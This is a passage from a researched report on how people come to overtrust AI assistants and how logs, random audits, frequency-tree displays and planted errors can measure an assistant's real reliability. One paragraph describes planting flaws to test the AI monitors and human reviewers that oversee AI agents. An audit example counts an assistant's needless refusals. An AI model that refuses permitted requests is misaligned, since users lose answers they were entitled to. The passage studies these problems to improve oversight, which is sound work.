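| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% (after roughly 750 sessions) |
| Work steps that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

The second row makes it less certain that the first reflects growing complacency. Anthropic interprets the two together as a change of strategy. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but a user who has switched to automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. More interruptions could therefore mean that experienced users watch closely, or simply that they have given up the option of refusing permission.

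Anthropic's report, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects "a steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users who always wanted more automation but took time to change the settings. People who gave up on the agent after bad experiences never reached 750 sessions, which would also make experienced users look more trusting.

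Users who approve each action manually may not be checking much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people don't necessarily understand permission requests, and that they pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times. A user who turns on automatic approval after clicking "yes" hundreds of times may therefore be giving up very little oversight.

Reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions are separate habits, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that little is known about whether people who are careful about one are careful about the other. Intending to be careful does not reliably predict careful behavior in either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

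Other usage data show that people often object to an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real coding sessions in which users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. After about 46% of prompts, users responded to the agent's finished work with a correction, and they did so about as often when they left all the coding to the agent. Even so, code from those sessions introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone. Users may have corrected the faults they could see and missed the vulnerabilities, although differences between the projects could also explain the gap.

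Code reviews can become more lenient for reasons unrelated to agents, so leniency after developers adopt agents is weak evidence of complacency without a comparison group. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the changes to wider trends in software development.

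### Whether overweighted successes are to blame

None of these studies shows that giving successes too much weight causes automation bias. Showing this would require an experiment in which two groups see the same record, with the successes made more prominent for one group. The explanation would have strong support if that group then rated the assistant more highly, checked it less and accepted more of its errors.

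A good record can make people more likely to accept a later error, as it did for participants who received full feedback in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. But the assistant there had made no errors until then, so participants could have accepted this one without giving any evidence too much weight.

Dratsch and colleagues also began with successes, making the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists did poorly on those 12, as one would expect if the early successes had made them less careful. However, every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them.

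An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* comes closer to the required comparison. People classified samples of dark and light cells with an AI's recommendations. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time, which is the same information. A third group received no figure. In the first phase, on samples for which the AI gave wrong advice, the average error rate was 13% in the group told how often the AI was wrong, 20% in the group told how often it was right, and 29% in the group given no figure. The warning did not appear to affect performance when the AI was right.

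Emphasising the AI's errors therefore made people less likely to accept bad advice than emphasising its successes did. But people who were told about the successes made fewer errors on average than those who were told nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention to successes is itself the problem. People could tell from either figure that the AI was imperfect, and this warning may have made them more careful without lowering their estimate of its reliability. The experiment also varied how the AI's record was described, whereas most users form their opinion from cases they have seen.

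## Feedback, displays and training that show an assistant's errors

One way to correct people's impressions of a record is to summarise it, so they don't have to piece it together from separate cases. In 1965, Ward and Jenkins showed some people one case at a time, others a table of totals, and others both. People who saw the table were more likely to compare the two probabilities that make up ΔP, as Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues recount in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (2025).

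Shaklee and Tucker (1980), in *A rule analysis of judgments of covariation between events*, criticised how Ward and Jenkins had identified people's strategies. Ward and Jenkins had matched each person to the strategy whose predictions correlated best with that person's ratings. But the predictions of different strategies often correlated above 0.5 with one another, and sometimes at 0.8, so many people could have fitted several strategies almost equally well.

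But later experiments supported the same conclusion. Arkes and Harkness found that people who saw cases one at a time most often relied on cell a alone, while people who saw a table most often compared the confirming cases (a and d) with the disconfirming ones (b and c). The second method is better, but it is the same equal-weight tally that gives Assistant One a positive score when its flags carry no information.

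Arranging cases in a table is not enough by itself to improve people's judgments. Shaklee and Tucker gave 80 high-school students decks of cards to look through while deciding how two events were related. They told half of the students to sort the cards into a two-by-two table first. These students got 1.76 out of every three problems right, and the others got 1.75. Half of the students without instructions sorted the cards anyway, which may have hidden a small benefit.

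### Which summary works best

Barreiro and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same 32 patients to 256 people in Spain. Eighteen of the 24 patients who took a substance for a headache recovered, as did six of the eight who didn't take it. The recovery rate was 75% in both groups, so the substance was ineffective. Every participant had access to all 32 outcomes before rating how effective the substance was.

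| Presentation | Average rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 59 |
| Table of numbers | 54 |
| Table of small faces, one per patient | 45 |
| Frequency tree | 40 |

A frequency tree starts with all the patients, splits them by whether they took the substance, and then splits each group by whether they recovered. The tree and the table of faces both produced significantly lower ratings than single cases did, but the ordinary table of numbers did not.

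The tree also showed the total for each group, which people need to work out the two recovery rates. In a second experiment with 390 new participants, Barreiro and colleagues therefore added these totals to a table of numbers, and also tried colouring the two rows differently. Neither change helped, as the average ratings were 49 with totals and 53 with colours, compared with 51 for a plain table.

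Participants were also asked to explain their ratings. About a third of those who gave a usable explanation had considered only the patients who took the substance, and they gave an average rating of 72. Those who compared the two recovery rates gave an average of 24. In a third experiment, people were more likely to make this comparison when they saw a tree, so its branches probably help people find the right calculation.

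Some people noticed that the two rates were equal and still gave a high rating. Several seemed to think the question was about the recovery rate among patients who took the substance. An engineer could make the same mistake with a review tool by reading "80% of flags were right" as an answer to a question about unflagged changes.

### A display for an AI assistant

A review tool's display could follow the branches of a frequency tree. It would start with all the changes, split them into flagged and unflagged, and divide each group by what people later found. Unchecked changes need their own column, because readers might otherwise count them as successes. Suppose Assistant Two's team has checked all 20 flagged changes and a random 20 of the 80 unflagged ones.

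| | All changes | Found defective | Found sound | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 1 | 19 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 23 | 60 |

The totals in the bottom row overstate the base rate of defects. They show 17 defects in 40 checked changes, or 42.5%, but the team checked every flagged change and only a quarter of the unflagged ones. It found one defect in the 20 unflagged changes it checked, which suggests about four in all 80. Adding the 16 defects in flagged changes gives an estimated base rate of 20%. The display should show this estimate and leave out the 42.5% figure.

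It should also give a range for the unflagged changes. One defect in a random sample of 20 is consistent with a long-run rate from almost zero to about 25%. The engineer with twenty minutes cares most about this row, but it has the least evidence behind it. Getting a random sample is a separate problem.

The experiments on frequency trees used invented medicines and complete records. Engineers might find a display with 60 unchecked cases harder to read, and a tree would not account for defects that the checkers missed.

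### Better judgment or less trust

All three experiments by Barreiro and colleagues used a useless substance, so a lower rating was always more accurate, and someone who had become suspicious of everything would have looked like a better judge. An earlier experiment by Vallée-Tourangeau and others, which Barreiro and colleagues summarise, is more reassuring. ΔP was zero in three of its problems and 0.5 in the other three, and people who saw frequency trees told the two kinds of problem apart better than people who saw a table or a written description.

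Remedies for overtrust in AI need the same kind of test. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user follows 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and otherwise chooses the opposite answer. The table compares two ways a warning might change her behaviour.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Her correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
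| Before the warning | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| She trusts everything less | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 |
| She becomes more discriminating | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

Either change cuts the number of errors she accepts from 18 to 10. But she makes 24 fewer correct decisions with general distrust, and eight more with discrimination. If a study counted only accepted errors, the two changes would appear equally successful.

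### Outcome feedback

Telling people the correct answer after each case shows them results they would otherwise miss. It could also teach them when to follow an assistant, if its right and wrong answers differ in some way they can notice.

Few experiments on AI advice have given people this chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback in any of their conditions.

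Berger and colleagues measured joint performance with Hedges' g, the gap between the human–AI team's performance and that of its better member, measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means the team beat both members. Some of the AIs also explained their answers.

| | Number of results | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, all studies | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback, all studies | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
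| Feedback and explanations | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations were associated with worse joint performance when people received no feedback (the interval excludes zero). With feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, a wrong answer with a convincing explanation can go unnoticed.

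Better joint performance would be a good sign of discrimination. A user who always copies the AI can only match it, so on questions with a right and a wrong answer, a team can beat both its members only if the user accepts some of the AI's answers and rejects others. (With numerical estimates, averaging two opinions can also help.) But none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so these figures are correlations. The studies that offered feedback may have used tasks where people and AI worked well together anyway. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other study characteristics one at a time.

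*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) assigned feedback at random in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. Some learned the true outcome after each revision. Some saw a chart of the factors that influenced the model, either overall or for that couple. Others got both or neither.

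The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who moved from 40% to 60% when the AI's estimate was 80% would have a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised this weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had smaller effects, which were not reliable across the two experiments. Combining charts with feedback brought no extra benefit.

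That last result concerns how much people used the advice, not how well they performed, so it does not contradict the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues found only modest effects on the accuracy of people's final estimates.

So feedback made people trust this AI more, which was reasonable because the AI was on average more accurate than they were. But we can't tell from an average weight whether people moved further towards good estimates than towards bad ones, and they had little chance to learn the difference from about a dozen couples. A good record can also make the next error more persuasive, as it did for participants with full feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

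Berger and colleagues note that people learn less from feedback when it is late or inaccurate, or when nothing about a case helps to predict the answer. If feedback arrives mainly for successes, people will still judge the assistant's reliability mostly from its successes.

### Stated accuracy

When users can't get feedback on individual cases, a vendor can publish an overall accuracy figure. Lu and Yin found that telling participants how a model had performed can make their reliance on it more sensitive to its quality.

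A published error rate also reflects errors that a user has not yet seen. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, 36% of users will see no error in their first 20 answers, even if they check every one. The assistant would seem perfect to these users, and a published error rate of 5% would correct that impression.

But people don't necessarily adopt the figure as their own estimate. In one of the ship experiments, students' starting estimates averaged below the accuracy figure the researchers had given them. Berger and colleagues also cite research in which people made decisions closer to the predictions of probability theory when they had experienced the probabilities through repeated cases than when they had only read about them. Giving people both a figure and a period of supervised practice may therefore work better than giving them either alone, although this is an inference from separate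 experiments.

The accuracy figure may also be wrong for the user's own work. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that an AI's accuracy on a fixed set of test cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data. A change in the base rate alone can make the figure wrong, as it did when Assistants One and Two swapped teams.

A correct accuracy figure can help a user choose between assistants, but to decide which of an assistant's answers to reject, she needs information about each answer. If she knows only that the assistant is more accurate than she is, she does best to follow it every time, which means accepting its errors too.

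### Confidence in each answer

A confidence score is meant to provide that information. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference on AI in 2026, tested what happens when such scores are misleading. The 184 participants tried to solve 20 logic puzzles alone. For each puzzle, they then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. They got no feedback on which answers were right.

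The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved only about a quarter of them without help. The confidence label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on the remaining five.

| | Label matched the answer | Label was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 20 points | 2 points |
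| Tendency to give up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Tendency to reject right advice and stay wrong | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness of the advice (out of 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The two tendencies are measured as odds ratios, where 1 means the harmful response was as common as the helpful one. High confidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but low confidence on a right answer had a larger effect, because people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it.

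Participants therefore responded differently to different labels, which helped them only when the labels were good. They had no feedback to show them that many labels were misleading. Their usefulness ratings differed little between matching and misleading labels, but more between high-confidence (2.48) and low-confidence (1.87) labels. A team that relied on users' opinions would probably not discover that its assistant's confidence scores were poor.

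The matching and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, so differences between the puzzles could have contributed to the result. Because every answer had a label, the study also can't show whether labels are better than no labels.

Fregosi and colleagues call the misleading labels "miscalibrated", but even a well-calibrated system will produce some of them. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about ten should be wrong. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the scores are informative. An assistant that scored every answer 80% and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. A record of how many answers the assistant had given at each confidence level, and how often they were right, would be more useful to her.

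### Demonstrations of failure

Another approach is to show people an assistant's mistakes before they start to depend on it. A study by He and colleagues tested a demanding version of this with 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review alone, saw an AI's answer with the words that had influenced it highlighted, and then judged the review again. They completed two sets of ten reviews without feedback, and the AI was right on eight in each set.

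Between the two sets, three groups "debugged" the AI on eight other reviews. They decided whether its answer was right, corrected its highlighting, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The table gives the averages for the three debugging groups.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
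| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The last two figures both fell. People followed less of the good advice and were no better at resisting the bad. If they had become more discriminating, at least one figure should have risen without a fall in the other. The debugging may not have caused these changes, because they did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Tiredness could have had the same effect.

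The exercise also seems to have addressed the wrong problem, since showing the AI's errors was unlikely to help people who already trusted it too little. Participants thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. Their final answers were right 64% of the time across all groups and both sets, so they would have done better by copying the AI every time.

The demonstration also understated the AI's accuracy. The AI was wrong on half of the eight debugging reviews but on only a fifth of the others. He and colleagues chose this balance to show both strengths and weaknesses, but anyone who took the eight reviews as typical would have concluded that the AI did no better than chance. People's estimates hardly changed, though. They fell from 6.0 to 5.6 in the group that saw the worst examples first and rose from 5.9 to 6.1 in the group that saw the best ones first,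 and neither change was statistically reliable.

Information about errors does not always reduce trust. In the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who learned why an aid might fail trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The warning in the cell-classification experiment was much simpler and produced the best result. Unlike the debugging exercise, it told people the AI's true error rate. People who saw it accepted fewer of the AI's errors and apparently did no worse when the AI was right, which suggests they got better at telling its errors from its correct answers.

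A demonstration might be more useful if it showed people where an assistant fails. Engineers could learn, for example, that a review tool finds a much smaller share of the defects in very large changes than in small ones. They would then have a reason to read the large changes closely without distrusting the tool's comments on the smaller changes.

### Lessons in testing causal claims

Psychologists have also tried to teach the general skill of judging whether one thing causes another. Some of these lessons provide the clearest evidence that students got better at telling effective treatments from ineffective ones, because the researchers tested them on one of each.

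*Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* describes an 80-minute lesson that Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) taught to teenagers at a summer camp. They first persuaded the students that a small piece of ferrite improved physical and mental performance. The students did puzzles while wearing it but never without it, and did physical exercises first without it and then with it, after they had warmed up. The instructors then explained what was wrong with these tests and taught the students to compare how often people recover with and without a treatment.

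Half of the students judged two invented drugs before the lesson, and half judged them afterwards. For each drug, they chose which of 40 patients to treat and saw whether each patient recovered. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Tested before the lesson | Tested after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drug (75% recovered with or without it) | 62 | 31 |
| Effective drug (75% recovered with it, 12.5% without it) | 70 | 72 |

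The gap between the two drugs' ratings grew from 9 points to 41. If the lesson had only made students suspicious, the rating of the effective drug would have fallen too.

However, *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* notes that the test closely resembled the lesson, so students might not have been able to apply what they had learned elsewhere. Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, partly answered this objection. They tested a similar lesson with 1,668 students in 40 Spanish schools, and it again reduced the illusion without significantly changing ratings of the effective drug. Six months later, students from ten of the schools did a task with the same structure but a new story, in which they judged injections that were supposed to cause mutations in aliens. About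 half of the original benefit remained, and the students still recognised the injection that worked.

The lesson worked partly by changing which cases students chose to see. In the large study, students who had not yet taken the lesson gave the useless drug to about 66% of patients. Those who had taken it gave the drug to 53%, so they saw more of the untreated patients they needed for comparison.

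Shorter instruction has smaller effects. Shaklee and Tucker spent about five minutes discussing with students how two events can be related, which raised the students' score from 1.6 to 1.9 correct answers out of every three problems. Four of the nine problems contained a real relationship, so answering "no relationship" more often would have made students get more of those four wrong.

Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, tested written instructions on why drug trials include untreated patients. Some participants read only a short text, and others also practised on three examples with feedback. The drug they then judged was always useless, so lower ratings could have come from general distrust. All participants learned every patient's outcome.

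When people chose whom to treat, one patient at a time, the instructions lowered their ratings by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Nearly half of this reduction came from treating fewer patients, and the rest was not statistically significant. When the researchers decided who received the drug, the instructions had little clear effect. The instructions worked better when people saw all the results in a single summary. There, the text alone lowered ratings by about 8 points, and the text with examples lowered them by about 11. Even then, people who saw a high recovery rate tended to think the drug worked.

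Longer lessons may overcome some of this difficulty. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes later versions for undergraduates that reduced the illusion whether participants chose the cases or only observed them.

None of these lessons involved AI. An engineer can't control how often her review tool flags a change, but she can read some of the changes it doesn't flag, much as the students learned to leave some patients untreated. If the results by Chow and colleagues carry over, she would get more from such a lesson by then seeing her findings together in a summary than by having to remember them from separate reviews.

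## Logs, random audits and planted test cases

Even a good display only summarises the record a team has kept. Memory is a poor record, since users of AI agents did not think of many failures that they recognised from a description. It is better to log every case as it happens and then check some of them, whether or not anyone noticed a problem.

### What to record

A log for a review tool or a question-answering assistant needs five fields.

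| Field | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Review of a 1,200-line change to the payment code | Reliability differs between kinds of task |
| Model version | Name and version of the tool and its underlying model | An update can change which errors the tool makes |
| Output | "No issues found", with the full text of any comment, answer or refusal | Silences and refusals otherwise leave no trace |
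| Person's prediction | "90% likely to be sound", entered before checking | Shows whether her confidence matches the results |
| Verified outcome | Right, wrong or unknown, with the date and the checker's name | Supplies the evidence of reliability |

Software can fill in the first three fields for every case, so a case enters the log whether or not anyone notices it. The prediction takes effort, so a team might ask for it only when it is about to check a case. The prediction has to be recorded before the check, because someone who already knows the outcome may misremember what she expected. If an engineer gives 50 unflagged changes an average 90% chance of being sound, and 40 of them (80%) are, she has been overconfident by ten percentage points.

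She could also write down her own answer before seeing the assistant's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. This would change how she works as well as measure it, so a team's earlier results may no longer apply once it starts doing this.

A log needs a separate value for "unknown", so that nobody counts a blank as a success. In the earlier example of selective feedback, the user knew of 48 right answers and 5 wrong ones out of 100. With the other 47 marked as unknown, she can conclude only that the assistant got between 48% and 95% of the answers right. That range is wide, but it contains the true figure of 80%.

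The log should also distinguish cases that nobody checked from cases that someone checked without reaching a verdict. Many of the cases checked without a verdict will probably be hard questions, so leaving them out would make the assistant look better than it is. The team should also add new verdicts without deleting old ones, because a code change that looked sound in March may crash a customer's program in June.

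### Choosing cases at random

The team can narrow the 48–95% range by checking some of the unknown cases. Cases that look suspicious will have more errors than is typical, and cases that are quick to check will probably have fewer. A computer should therefore draw the cases at random from the log, and the auditors shouldn't swap a difficult case for an easier one. Suspicious cases are still worth investigating, but the team should count those results separately.

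Refusals need their own sample because most assistants refuse only a small share of requests. If an assistant answered 900 of 1,000 logged questions and declined 100, a random draw of 150 would include only about 15 refusals. An audit team can instead randomly draw 100 of the answers and 50 of the refusals. It then has the assistant answer the 50 declined questions and counts a refusal as needless if the answer is right.

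| | In the log | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900 | 100 | 10 wrong answers | 90 |
| Refusals | 100 | 50 | 20 needless refusals | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 30 | 130 |

Each audited answer represents nine answers in the log, and each audited refusal represents two refusals. The log therefore contains an estimated 90 wrong answers and 40 misses, for an accuracy of 87%. Without this weighting, the 30 errors in 150 audited cases would give an accuracy of only 80%, because refusals make up a third of the audit but a tenth of the log. Auditing only the answers would have given 90%.

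With samples of this size, the true accuracy is plausibly between 82% and 92%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the answers, so a team that wanted only the overall figure should have spent more of its time on them. Reviewing the extra refusals mainly improves the estimate of how often the assistant declines needlessly. That estimate, 40%, is accurate to within about 10 points either way, whereas with 15 refusals the margin would have been more than 20.

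The single figure of 87% also gives a needless refusal the same weight as a wrong answer. In medicine or law, a wrong answer may be much worse, so the team should report the 90 and the 40 separately.

### How little a clean sample proves

An audit that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. If an assistant has an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

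Thirty checks without an error are still compatible with an assistant that gets nearly one case in ten wrong. The usual 95% limit is the error rate at which a sample with no errors would occur 5% of the time. This limit is 9.5% for 30 checks and about 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a good approximation.

A single error in 30 checks raises the limit to about 15%. The limits also assume that the checks are a random sample from one assistant doing one mix of work. If the team ran 100 of its 300 checks on each of three successive versions of the assistant, and the versions may differ, the team can only say that each version's error rate is probably below 3%.

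Ruling out an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 clean checks, which few teams could carry out. All these calculations assume that the auditors recognise an error when they see one.

### Planting errors to find out what people miss

Someone who plants errors knows how many there are and can count how many the reviewers find. This gives the share of errors that a user notices, which was missing from the visible record. If the user who noticed 5 errors in 100 answers catches a quarter of the errors that a colleague plants, she can estimate that the assistant made about 20 errors in those 100 answers.

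The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors match real ones in difficulty. If the colleague plants mistakes that are easier to spot than the assistant's and she catches half of them, she will conclude that the assistant made 10 errors and is 90% reliable, when it is 80% reliable.

Airports have the longest experience with planted test cases. Their screening machines use threat image projection, or TIP, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require it. When a screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, she examines the image again without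 it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering nearly 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

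Scores on projected threats were good enough to rank screeners, but they did not give the true detection rate. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projected threats to catch 90% of real ones.

Ranking individual screeners also took many planted cases. Buser and colleagues calculated statistical reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. In the earlier years, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score can send someone for retraining, took an average of 481 threats, but the average screener saw 345 in six months.

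Software teams would have few planted bugs per engineer. An engineer who catches 15 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 75%, but her long-run rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Pooling the whole team's results would give a more useful figure.

### Whether planted cases improve detection

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly to keep screeners alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Users of a good AI assistant face a similar problem because its errors become rarer as it improves.

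Adding targets does not reliably help people detect rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It placed short bursts of common targets with feedback among longer periods of rare targets without feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

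Feedback may even be unhelpful. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check for rare fake IDs, found no support for feedback as a remedy for misses. When fakes and genuine IDs were unequally common, feedback changed how readily people called an ID a fake. According to the study, feedback on every case would also be impossible in real security work, since nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. Planted cases do allow feedback, because someone knows the right answer in advance.

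At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a growing share of projected threats over the four years. They may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognise images that the system reused. The study had no group of screeners working without projected threats, so it can't show whether the projections helped them find real ones.

### Realism and changed expectations

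Some projected threats look fake. In the 2022 study, screeners rated a representative sample and found visible artifacts in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much these artifacts mattered by having 83 professional screeners search 600 of the airport's images in a simulated task. Each set also included 450 images with no threat.

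Their sample also shows how weighting works. Airport screeners had missed only 12% of the projected threats, but the researchers made misses 25% of their sample so that they would have enough to study. When they reported how common artifacts were, they corrected for this, in effect counting each missed image as about half an image.

The artifacts had a small effect. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to spot, and they appeared in about one image in six. Excluding them would have raised the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. Uncluttered bags had a larger effect. When the researchers left out those images, the detection rate fell by about 10 points, and a real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag. A planted bug could likewise look natural and still be too easy to find because it sits in a short, simple change.

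Planted cases also change what people expect. *How one block of trials influences the next* found that the share of diseased images in one set of skin lesions, and the feedback people received on that set, still affected their decisions in the next. An engineer who knows that 3% of the changes she reviews contain planted bugs may read more carefully than usual, so her catch rate in a one-week test could overstate how careful she is during the rest of the year.

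Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever meet projected threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains no projection. They recommend keeping the covert tests, which use real objects and also cover hand searches.

The airport's records contained no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have scored 100%. A team that plants bugs should therefore also include changes it knows are sound, and count how often reviewers object to them.

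### Planted errors in work done with AI

The X-ray machines in the study by Buser and colleagues did not detect explosives automatically, so the scores measured people working without that help. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) report in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* that airports are now introducing AI that looks for prohibited items. If the AI marks a planted threat, the screener's correct response is little evidence that she would have found it herself, so the informative cases are the ones that the AI misses.

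*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a measure for companies that use AI monitors to watch their AI agents. The companies would plant flaws and count how many got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. For example, if a company planted 100 flaws, the monitors might flag 90, all of which people confirm, and people might find three of the other ten. The whole system would have caught 93%, but the human reviewers would have caught only 30% of what the monitors missed. The companies would also time each stage, from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the repair.

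The trial of 44 physicians with AI training also used planted errors, but only in advice on six fictitious cases. It did not test whether planting errors in a doctor's everyday work, and then revealing them, would help her judge AI advice better. Testing that would require randomly assigning AI-assisted reviewers to work with or without planted errors and comparing how many unplanted errors each group caught.

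Researchers also plant errors to test AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The test would not have revealed this weakness if he had planted only mistaken statements.

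Litvak did not measure false positives. Nobody knows how closely the mix of planted errors matches the mix in real papers, so the systems' catch rate on published research could be higher or lower than 71%.

A record should also include some tests of people working without the assistant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why. In its numerical example, a better automated checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then stops giving its staff routine practice, and when the checker first fails, they catch only 21.5% of errors. With the poorer checker, staff would have kept practising and caught 75%.

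These numbers are illustrative, but Gan and Gan also cite evidence from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall. Regular testing has a precedent in nuclear regulation, where American reactor operators have to pass an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies.

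### Software that keeps the record

A computer can also turn verified outcomes into estimates of reliability. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) built software that does this for an AI model that consults six other models as advisers. The software starts by giving each adviser an even chance of being right. Whenever an answer is verified as right or wrong, it updates its estimate for that adviser on similar questions. It uses the estimates to weight each adviser and to predict whether the main model would do better alone.

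Verifying the outcomes of only about 1% of the questions, or roughly 170, noticeably improved the results. In a separate test, the software assigned parts of a task to different AI workers, and more tasks succeeded than when the assignments followed a count of each worker's past successes.

Its estimates could still be badly wrong. Feng and colleagues replaced the advisers' answers with misleading ones until almost none were right, and the software still rated the advisers at around 20%. They attribute this to the formula, which always allows for chance. The estimate would settle near 16% for an adviser that was always wrong on the same kind of question and, by the same arithmetic, near 84% for one that was always right. The students in the ship-classification experiments made similar errors, overrating a poor aid and underrating an excellent one.

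The main model can often still make a good choice, because it only has to identify the better option. But a manager could mistake the 20% for a measured success rate, so the raw counts of verified outcomes should appear beside any such estimate. The software also gives old and new outcomes equal weight, so someone should restart the record after an update.

### What the EU AI Act requires

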